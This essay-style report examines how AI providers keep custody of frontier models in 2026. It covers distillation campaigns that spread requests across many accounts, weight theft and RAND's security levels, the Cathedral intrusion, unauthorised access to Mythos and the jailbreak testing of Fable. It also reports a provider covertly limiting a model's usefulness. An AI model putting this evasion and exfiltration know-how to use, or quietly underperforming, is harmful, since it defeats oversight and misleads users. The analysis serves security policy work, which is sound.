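The agencies base their stronger conclusion on the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns, which are good evidence of how much the companies wanted the answers but weaker evidence of how much the answers helped. The best test would be to compare two training runs of the same model, one with the teacher's answers and one without. Only the Chinese developers could do this for their own models, and they have little reason to publish the outcome. The agencies may have secret evidence, and Toner made her judgment before the Alibaba letter, but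 her view seems more likely on the public evidence. Just Security's more modest claim, that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone, is hard to dispute.

The answer affects how long custody can protect anything. If distillation were the main cause, a provider that stopped it would restore much of its lead, and Chinese developers would find it hard to get far ahead of the models they copied. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. If the main causes are engineering and research, stopping distillation would delay the Chinese developers, but not for long.

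Reuters suggests that distillation could undercut American limits on chip sales to China, since a developer can draw on its rivals' models instead of doing all the work itself. Anthropic, which supports those limits, argues that distillation makes them more important, because distilling at this scale also takes advanced chips. Both effects are plausible, since a student model needs less computing power than a model that has to discover the same skills by trial and error, but still needs a good deal.

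### Making distillation harder

A provider can fight distillation only because it has custody of the model. Someone who distils an open model on their own computers can collect as many answers as the hardware will produce without being monitored.

Quotas are the simplest defence, but the campaigns of 2026 got round them by spreading requests across many accounts. The Alibaba campaign lasted 45 days and averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, fewer than many honest programmers send. By OpenAI's figures, the suspicious users of 24 and 25 July sent an average of four prompts each over the two days. A quota low enough to stop such campaigns would make the service useless to ordinary customers.

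Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is building a training set. The security agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage. But a university group testing a model, or a firm sorting a large archive, may also send thousands of nearly identical requests on its first day.

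Identity checks make fraudulent accounts harder to set up. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers exploited these most often. Honest users in these groups now face more obstacles, and some, such as students and very young companies, may have little paperwork to show. Even with these checks, a reseller can pass on access from an account that a real person opened.

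Another defence is to show less of the model's reasoning, since a model trained on worked solutions learns more than one trained on bare answers. After the July campaign, OpenAI fixed the fault that had exposed the protected reasoning, and said that other companies' models had the same weakness. But hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for users to check. An accountant who receives only a total, for example, can't see which invoice the model misread.

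The agencies' most troubling proposal is that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make them less useful for training. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it, which could be dangerous if the customer were a hospital. If the company refused to answer instead, the customer would at least know that something was wrong. The agencies report that Chinese companies already test the quality of answers to detect such defences, so honest customers might be more easily fooled than distillers.

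Toner expects many of these measures to catch legitimate users too, and warns against spending so much on distillation that companies neglect other threats. She prefers measures that help against several kinds of misuse, such as sharing information about attackers. This seems sensible, since providers can probably make distillation slower and more expensive but can't stop it while they sell useful answers to the public.

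### Developers who train their own models

Custody has no effect on a developer that builds an equally capable model without training on another model's answers. Building one mainly takes chips, data and skilled people, and the general methods are widely known. American restrictions led Anthropic to disable its newest models in June 2026, but the restrictions did not stop other developers from training or publishing theirs.

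The secret of the atomic bomb could also be copied. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Soviet spies had obtained the design of an American plutonium bomb, which saved time, but Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract the plutonium. Distillation similarly saves an AI developer some of the work.

For AI the interval is much shorter. In late 2026 the best open models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones. People usually measure this lag by counting the months from when a closed model first reaches a certain score on a set of tests to when an open model does. The result depends heavily on where the count starts. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September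 2024 and the full version in December, so the lag was about four months from the preview or about six weeks from the full release. It would be longer if counted from the day o1 first worked inside OpenAI.

Tests can also make the lag look shorter than it is. A developer can distil the skills that popular tests measure, and its model may then do worse on unfamiliar work. For safety, the average lag matters less than the lag in particular dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software. An open model could match the leaders in one of these abilities and be far behind in another.

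Custody therefore provides a delay of some months before people can get something similar elsewhere. That is less than the year or more that the consultants of 1946 hoped to gain, but it can still be useful. If a closed model can find flaws in widely used software, its provider can give that software's maintainers access to it, and they can repair many of the flaws before an open model with the same ability arrives. A few months would help much less against a new biological weapon, because a vaccine usually takes longer to develop, test and distribute.

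The Soviet test ended the American monopoly permanently, but the AI lag starts again with each new generation of models. A provider that keeps custody of every new model gets a few months each time, as long as it stays ahead. The lag ends when any capable developer publishes an equivalent, so three careful companies gain little from guarding their models if a fourth can match them and is willing to release the weights. Someone who steals the weights doesn't have to wait at all.

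## Theft of weights: what custody depends on

A provider can't recover from the theft of a model's weights, because the thief gets everything the model can do, including anything the provider had decided not to sell. Most other failures of structured access, such as a jailbreak, a distillation campaign or unauthorised use of a restricted model, are recoverable because the weights are still only on the provider's machines.

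VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI as saying that it offers its most capable models through an API so that the weights and source code "remain controlled." An API keeps customers from getting the weights, but protecting the weights from theft is a separate and much harder task.

### A theft with nothing missing

Nuclear inspectors look for missing material with a simple sum. They take the stock at the start of a period, add what arrived, then subtract what left and what they measure at the end:

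missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a store starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30, it should end with 90. If inspectors find only 82, then 8 kilograms are missing, which the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. This accounting is less reliable for a big plant. One that extracts 8,000 kilograms a year, and measures it to within 1 per cent, could lose 80 kilograms within the measurement error, so inspectors also rely on cameras and seals. Still, theft leaves a shortage that an audit can look for, because plutonium can't be in two places at once.

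A similar audit of weights would not detect a theft, because copying leaves the provider's file unchanged. Any evidence is indirect, such as a record that somebody opened the file at an odd hour, or an unusual flow of data out of the building. A provider that misses these signs may believe for years that it is the only holder of the weights.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), counted one certain and one arguable leak of a model among the best of its time. The models were Meta's LLaMA and one from Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Both leaks became known because somebody posted the files online, which a government that stole weights for its own use would have no reason to do. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.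 The short list of known leaks is therefore weak evidence that weights are safe.

A government that diverts enough plutonium for two bombs can make only two, but a thief with one copy of a model can run it on as many computers as they can get, or pass it to an ally. Even if a thief or a licensee promises to delete the file, they may have kept another copy.

### RAND's five levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and set out five security levels (SLs), each defined by the kind of attacker it should withstand.

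| Level | Attacker | Some of what RAND asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Ordinary access controls and the protections of a modern cloud service |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on staff computers; outside reviews of security |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
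| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving users; eight layers |

The most capable states can each mount more than a hundred SL4 operations a year, but only a handful at SL5. RAND's definitions also become more cautious at higher levels. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers.

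A company has to defend against many kinds of theft at once to reach any of the higher security levels. RAND counts 38, and a strong defense against one doesn't make up for neglecting another. A company may guard its main servers very well and still lose the model through an extra copy on a less secure machine. SL2 leaves a particularly large gap because it doesn't cover the company's own employees, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

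### Protections inside the company

Protecting weights is harder because they can't stay in a vault. Researchers spend months training and testing a model, and while it serves customers, its weights are in the memory of many machines.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have authority to access the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. There is less to disagree about if staff can work without handling the weights file, and RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require the freedom to read all its weights. From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends that even authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. A researcher could then run experiments on the model but couldn't download it. This is structured access applied to the company's own employees,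 and it has the familiar limit that somebody still has to run the machines behind the interface.

For staff with access to the weights, RAND recommends that more than one person approve any sensitive action, that the company monitor what staff do with the weights and, at SL4, that it occasionally test employees' integrity. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious danger, but they agreed much less about measures that would damage collaboration and workplace culture. A laboratory that adopts such measures may well lose some researchers to one that doesn't.

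A company can easily encrypt weights on a disk or during a transfer, but a processor normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Someone who controls the machine may then be able to read them, which matters when a developer rents its computers from another firm. With confidential computing, the chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the machine's operator can't read, and it gets the key only after proving that it is running approved software. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured this as the next step. In mid-2024 RAND thought it feasible in the near term but not yet ready for everyday use.

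### Nine days for a terabyte

The size of a model's weights helps a provider protect them from theft. They fill a terabyte or more, and the provider can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. The model's general design, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to remember.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The file is then a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At ten megabits per second, it takes about nine days.

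The same limit applies to the answers the provider sells, so it matters how much bandwidth they need. If a token takes about four bytes and each user receives 50 tokens a second, each user needs about 1,600 bits per second.

| Limit on outbound data | Time to send the weights | Users who can receive text at the same time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | About 625,000 |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | About 6,250 |
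| 0.25 megabits per second | About a year | About 160 |

RAND reports a heated debate over such limits. Some experts called them extremely useful and hardly any burden on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The figures in the table suggest that both sides are partly right. Text needs so little bandwidth that a group of machines serving a few thousand people could work within ten megabits. But a popular service has far more users and needs many such groups, so the provider has to watch the total as well as each group's share. Pictures and video need much more bandwidth. The provider also has to move weights between its own data centres, so it must make exceptions to the limit and guard them carefully.

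Nine days is much shorter than the one to three years that the scientists of 1946 estimated a country without separation plants would need to make bombs from denatured material. But denaturing slows down someone who already has the fuel, whereas a limit on outbound data slows down the theft itself, while the provider can still stop it. If the provider notices on the fourth day and cuts the connection, the thief has less than half the file, which is probably of little use without the rest. The limit doesn't help if the provider notices only on the tenth day, after the whole file has been copied. It also doesn't stop someone from walking out with the weights on a hard drive, which is why RAND's highest security level also has strict rules about what anyone can carry out of the room.

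After copying the weights, the thief needs computers to run them. A terabyte of weights has to fit into fast memory, and a common older data-centre chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the thief needs at least 13 chips, and more for a working system. Hyperstack's 32 rented chips, at $64 an hour, ran a file 1.5 times that size. According to RAND, the thief must also know how the model's layers fit together, but may be able to work this out from the weights.

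| | Diverting denatured uranium | Stealing weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the owner has left | Less fuel | The same file |
| What others might notice | Missing fuel, and a new separation plant | Unusual access or traffic, if somebody is watching |
| Equipment the thief needs | A separation plant | A few dozen chips, which many firms rent out |
| Time from loss to use | Perhaps one to three years without a plant | Possibly less than a day |
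| What limits the harm | The amount of fuel | The number of computers |

The hardware requirement in the last row offers some protection. One copy of the model on 32 chips could advise a terrorist group, but a thief who wanted thousands of copies working at once would need something like a data centre. Few criminal groups could get one, though any government with a serious interest in stealing the model probably has one already.

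### The incidents of autumn 2026

Two incidents in autumn 2026 tested the security of leading laboratories, although neither is known to have involved weights.

In October, Cathedral, a security start-up, said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that they took less than 12 hours. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Cathedral's researchers reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and staff messages. Anthropic said that they did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or the weights. It also said that it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and closed off the access the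 same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking Anthropic's bug bounty rules. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

A company should guard its weights more closely than its sales records, so the intrusion is weak evidence about the defences around the weights. It is stronger evidence of what attackers can do, because a small firm's agents got into a leading laboratory's internal messages in half a day, and the laboratory noticed only part of what they were doing.

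ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that OpenAI found a hidden recording device on 30 September. The company concluded that one of its engineers had planted it, fired the engineer and told the FBI, which made an arrest on 9 October. Prosecutors allege that the engineer was trying to record sensitive conversations about the company's technology. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

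A recording of a meeting can reveal how to build a better model, but it can't capture a model's weights, because reading out a trillion of them at one per second would take about 32,000 years. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with knowledge of how to build better models, which people can pass on in a short conversation or pick up from a glance at a screen. Limits on outbound data don't prevent that. The knowledge is less immediately useful than weights, because whoever gets it still has to train a model, but it would help a rival developer catch up and so shorten the time for which custody of the weights matters.

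### Where the laboratories stand

Several laboratories have promised to raise their security as their models become more dangerous. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's scale and recommends SL2 for a model that could give serious help with biological weapons and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, including limits on outbound data, and aimed them mainly at attackers without a state's resources.

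Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the explanation that Anthropic had raised the standards of security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developer intends) that it must meet before training its next generation of models, and did not yet meet them. Amodei said that no incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety-related work. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, notes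 that Amodei could extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

Delaying training for security makes sense because a model's weights are worth stealing as soon as training has made them useful, long before any customer uses the model. As a similar precaution, the Authority in the 1946 plan was to keep only small stocks of bomb material. An AI developer can't keep a small stock of a model, because a thief needs only one copy, but it can delay training until it is ready to guard the weights.

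A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule that out. But the admission about security is credible, because a company that sells to governments and banks gains little from saying its protection falls short.

SL5, the highest level, has come closer since 2024, when RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings that could run a trained model at SL5 with proven technology. Their systems would be divided into strictly separate parts, some connected by devices that physically let data through in only one direction. Mathematical methods would be used to check that the most critical components behave as intended. These are still plans, and RAND recommends starting on detailed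 designs and prototypes. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at a common set of requirements, also appeared in 2026. In a proposal published by IFP, an American think tank, the researchers who defined the five levels call for a national sprint towards SL5. This suggests that no leading laboratory serves its public models at that level today.

It is harder to say which of the lower levels a particular laboratory has reached. RAND accepts that companies can't responsibly publish everything about their defences, since a list of weaknesses would help attackers, so the public has to take a good deal on trust. Inspectors inside the company could reduce this problem. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants independent evaluators to have access like that of employees, and says that Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could check a company's security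 claims without publishing the details, if somebody gave them that task. They wouldn't need to be able to copy the weights, and letting them do so would only add to the number of insiders who can.

### Whether protection can keep up

A defender of custody can reply that it can still work, because a provider can strengthen its security as its models become more dangerous. RAND designed its security levels for this purpose. A model that writes advertising copy may need only SL2, and the developer can reserve the expensive measures for models that could help someone build a weapon.

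As RAND notes, there is no point in guarding copies of a model that anyone can download. A provider therefore has to protect each model only for the months that it is ahead of the open ones. A thief who needs a year to prepare may end up with a model no better than one that is free online, although much of the preparation would still be useful for stealing the next one.

RAND expects SL4 to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below. At SL5, a company has to put security ahead of keeping its service running, and would probably need help from national security agencies. Some of the work could take years. In StanislavKrym's extract, Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that considers six weeks a lot to give up is unlikely to give up years unless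 its competitors have to do the same.

Attackers are improving too. The IFP proposal warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources, and Cathedral's agents are an early example. RAND defined its security levels by the attackers a laboratory can stop, not by a fixed list of security measures, so a laboratory that doesn't improve its security will fall to a lower level.

The experts disagreed most about determined states. Some told RAND that the measures at SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others said that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states if they made a theft a top priority. The second view seems closer to the truth for a model on the open internet, because RAND's report lists American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the victims of severe breaches. The report also mostly assumes that the attacking government is foreign.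 A company is in a much weaker position if its own government is willing to use force or the law against it, which is one argument for dividing control of the weights among several states.

A thief also needs to succeed only once. Suppose three companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of having their weights stolen in any year. These numbers are invented, but a 5 per cent annual risk would be respectable against the best attackers. The chance of at least one theft within five years is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 per cent. A theft may do little harm if the model is weak or nearly obsolete, but a single theft might be enough to cause a disaster if the model could help someone start an epidemic.

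I think the reply holds for theft by criminals and most insiders, but it probably fails for a publicly served model that a leading state badly wants. A provider could protect its most dangerous model better by serving it only from a data centre of the kind RAND proposes. But RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and trials, because their limited connections and fixed software make them unsuitable for general use. They also protect a model only after it is finished. The people who train it need to change their software every day, and they have the weights months before the model reaches such a centre.

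## Claude Mythos and Fable in 2026: tiered access and a government recall

Anthropic began offering Claude Mythos, a family of models, to selected organisations in April 2026. People it had not approved were reportedly using the first model on the day Anthropic announced it. In June the American government made Anthropic switch off the next one worldwide. These events test the parts of custody unrelated to theft: choosing users, filtering their requests and withdrawing a model. There is no public sign that anyone has stolen the weights of the Mythos models.

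### Mythos Preview and its chosen users

Claude Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that turned out to be exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

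Criminals want to find such flaws too, so Anthropic kept the model from the public. On 7 April it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model defensively, for example to scan their own code or simulate attacks on their systems, and to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and would then charge $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million received.

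On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It also predicts that many other companies will have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. The programme was thus an attempt to use the few months that custody provides to find and repair flaws. But Anthropic reported that checking and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them, so software maintainers may not have been able to use all of that time.

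### The uninvited users

Two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the first day. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a Reuters story, they used it regularly but not for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reports that they got in because one of them was a contractor for Anthropic and the group guessed the model's online location from what it knew of the company's past practices. That knowledge came from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models.

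Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The other details come from Bloomberg's documents and one unnamed person. If that account is right, the breach was fairly mild, because the group received the model's answers but not its weights, and Anthropic could still cut off its access. But the group reportedly still had access when the story appeared. Seeing every request doesn't help a provider much if it mistakes an intruder for an approved user.

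Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group had access to Mythos before CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, did. Anthropic had chosen the users itself, and responsibility for defending a country's networks did not guarantee access.

### One model with different filters

On 9 June Anthropic launched two models, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. Anthropic says they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or one that looks like part of a distillation campaign, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user is told.

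Anthropic could therefore create a tier of access by turning off some of the classifiers:

| Users | Risky requests about hacking | Requests about biology and chemistry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The public, with Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers most of them |
| Cyber-defence partners, with Mythos 5 | The new model answers | Opus 4.8 answers most of them |
| Selected biologists, under a planned programme | Opus 4.8 answers | The new model answers |

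A denatured model would lack Mythos's dangerous abilities no matter who held it. Fable's weights contain those abilities, so Fable was guarded rather than denatured. According to Anthropic's early figures, more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions never involved Opus, and the company said Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in those sessions. Someone who stole Fable's weights would have Mythos and would only have to remove the model's trained refusals.

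Anthropic relies more on the classifiers than on the model's refusals. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable, the company replied, according to SecurityWeek, that its strongest protections run separately from the model, so getting past the refusals does not disable them. That is a good answer to worries about customers, but the same separation would make the protections useless if the model were stolen.

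A clear advantage of guarding over denaturing is that the provider can adjust the safeguards later. Fable's first biology classifier blocked a lot of harmless work. Anthropic then consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it to allow more of this work, without having to train Fable again. A developer that had left biology out of the training data would have found it much harder to put back.

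A provider can also adjust a model without telling its customers. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had covertly limited Fable's usefulness for AI research, and backed down the day after the launch when researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

### What Fable's safeguards block

Hacking is hard to filter because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

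| Category | Examples | What Fable's classifiers are meant to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, hiding malicious software from antivirus programs | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can also find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
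| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws | Allow, with some blocked by mistake |

The share of blocked requests in the third row is large because Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block even requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable than for any earlier model. A user who slightly tricks the classifier will then usually get only help that falls within the margin, such as help in finding a simple flaw. The drawback is that programmers doing honest work sometimes get an answer from a weaker model.

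Besides classifiers and refusals, Anthropic uses other defences, including controls on who gets access and after-the-fact monitoring. For this monitoring, it keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, even when customers reach them through another cloud company. An attack split into many innocent-looking requests, such as a distillation campaign, may be visible only when someone examines the requests together. Anthropic promised not to train models on this data and to log every time a person views it. Some businesses can't accept having their data stored, and the company conceded that the rule had real drawbacks. In September it introduced an alternative. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers this equivalent to keeping no data, while still letting the company police misuse.

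### How well the safeguards held

Before the launch, the American government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. They were mainly looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock many forbidden tasks at once. Nobody found one, even after more than 1,000 hours of work in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. One outside partner sent Fable harmful requests about hacking, with and without 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. However, the UK institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

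These are good results, though Anthropic reported them itself and the testing was small compared with real use. The company later described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in a million of 200 million users spent ten hours trying to break it, they would put in 2,000 hours, about twice the minimum Anthropic gives for the bug bounty. Most would be less skilled than the testers, but they could keep trying for months.

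Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and that no provider can currently prevent this. Only a provider with custody can follow Anthropic's plan, which is to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to notice and stop any that succeed before people use them on a large scale.

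### OpenAI's trusted-access programme

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, also gives verified defenders more access than it gives the public. OpenAI describes it as based on identity and trust. According to IT Brief New Zealand, verified users meet fewer refusals on approved tasks, and a smaller group, under stricter checks and monitoring, can use a version that OpenAI has trained to be more permissive about security. Individuals who use the most permissive models must turn on extra account protection, while organisations can confirm that their logins resist phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords). These rules make it harder for a stranger to take over an approved account, but they would do less to stop an approved user from sharing access.

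Anthropic's tiers use the same model with different filters, while OpenAI's top tier also has different weights. This difference matters little for custody, because someone who stole the ordinary version could make it about as permissive as the top-tier one.

Both companies decide for themselves who qualifies. RUSI asks what published criteria the tiers are based on and what recourse people have if a company turns them down. It also reports that some security researchers do not understand what kind of access they have. In October Anthropic replaced its hand-picked list with three tiers that security teams can apply for. This is fairer to organisations Anthropic had overlooked, but it does little for a rejected applicant who has nowhere to appeal.

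### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, three days after Fable became public. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes the main passage, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring Mythos or Fable to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

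The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, but exempted permanent residents. A provider can see a customer's email address and payment card, but neither shows citizenship. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night and left its older models running. It has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship information, which could let it apply a similar order more narrowly.

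Anthropic later learned that the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this claim and Anthropic's account that the technique was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that were already known.

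Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports the company's tests of the Amazon technique. Several weaker models found the same flaws, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the American government could not recall. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic has an interest in the results, but they are specific enough for Amazon or the government to contradict, and Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with both.

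The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* gives another reason for the order, a concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Better filters on Fable would not have addressed that concern. Since the government published no reasons, outsiders cannot tell how much each concern influenced the order.

### Is an answer an export?

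Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had sent such letters about advanced chips for China but had never applied export controls to an AI model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One concerns military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, which makes it an odd basis for cutting off civilians in countries like Denmark. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

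It is harder to say whether anything had been exported. Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the weights would probably count as an export. An API customer never receives the weights, and the department said in 2016 that having potential access to a technology is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service that these rules do not cover.

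The department could reply that customers might use the answers to distil the model. Rozenshtein responds that people can also reconstruct a program's source code, with difficulty, from the version a computer runs, but the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner as an export. He considers another argument for the order, that an answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build hacking tools. But this would justify restricting only some answers, unless Anthropic's filters were too unreliable to separate out the dangerous ones.

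Rozenshtein calls the legal authority plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it "novel and uncertain". The second description seems more accurate, because the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law already covered it. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later.

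Export law fits structured access badly because it deals mainly with possession, and structured access lets people use a model without possessing it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". Reddie also notes that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them once they are public. The government left those models available while restricting one that its provider could still control.

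### Restoration in two stages

On 26 June a second letter let some users regain access. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, put the number at more than 100 American institutions. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

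| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | The public | Partners chosen by Anthropic |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 American institutions on the government's list |
| 1 July | The public | The American institutions, with talks continuing about other partners |

Before the order, Anthropic chose the users of Mythos in consultation with the government. After 26 June the government had the final say, and Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait for access. Some of them maintain power, water and hospital systems, so the order, which was meant to prevent cyberattacks, also deprived defenders in allied countries of a tool for preventing them.

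The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet these commitments.

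Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but interrupted harmless programming more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, a testing centre inside the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that summary is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when it acted.

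### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary review

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that security agencies were to build a classified test of hacking ability, and that developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review. The order stated that it did not create any licensing requirement.

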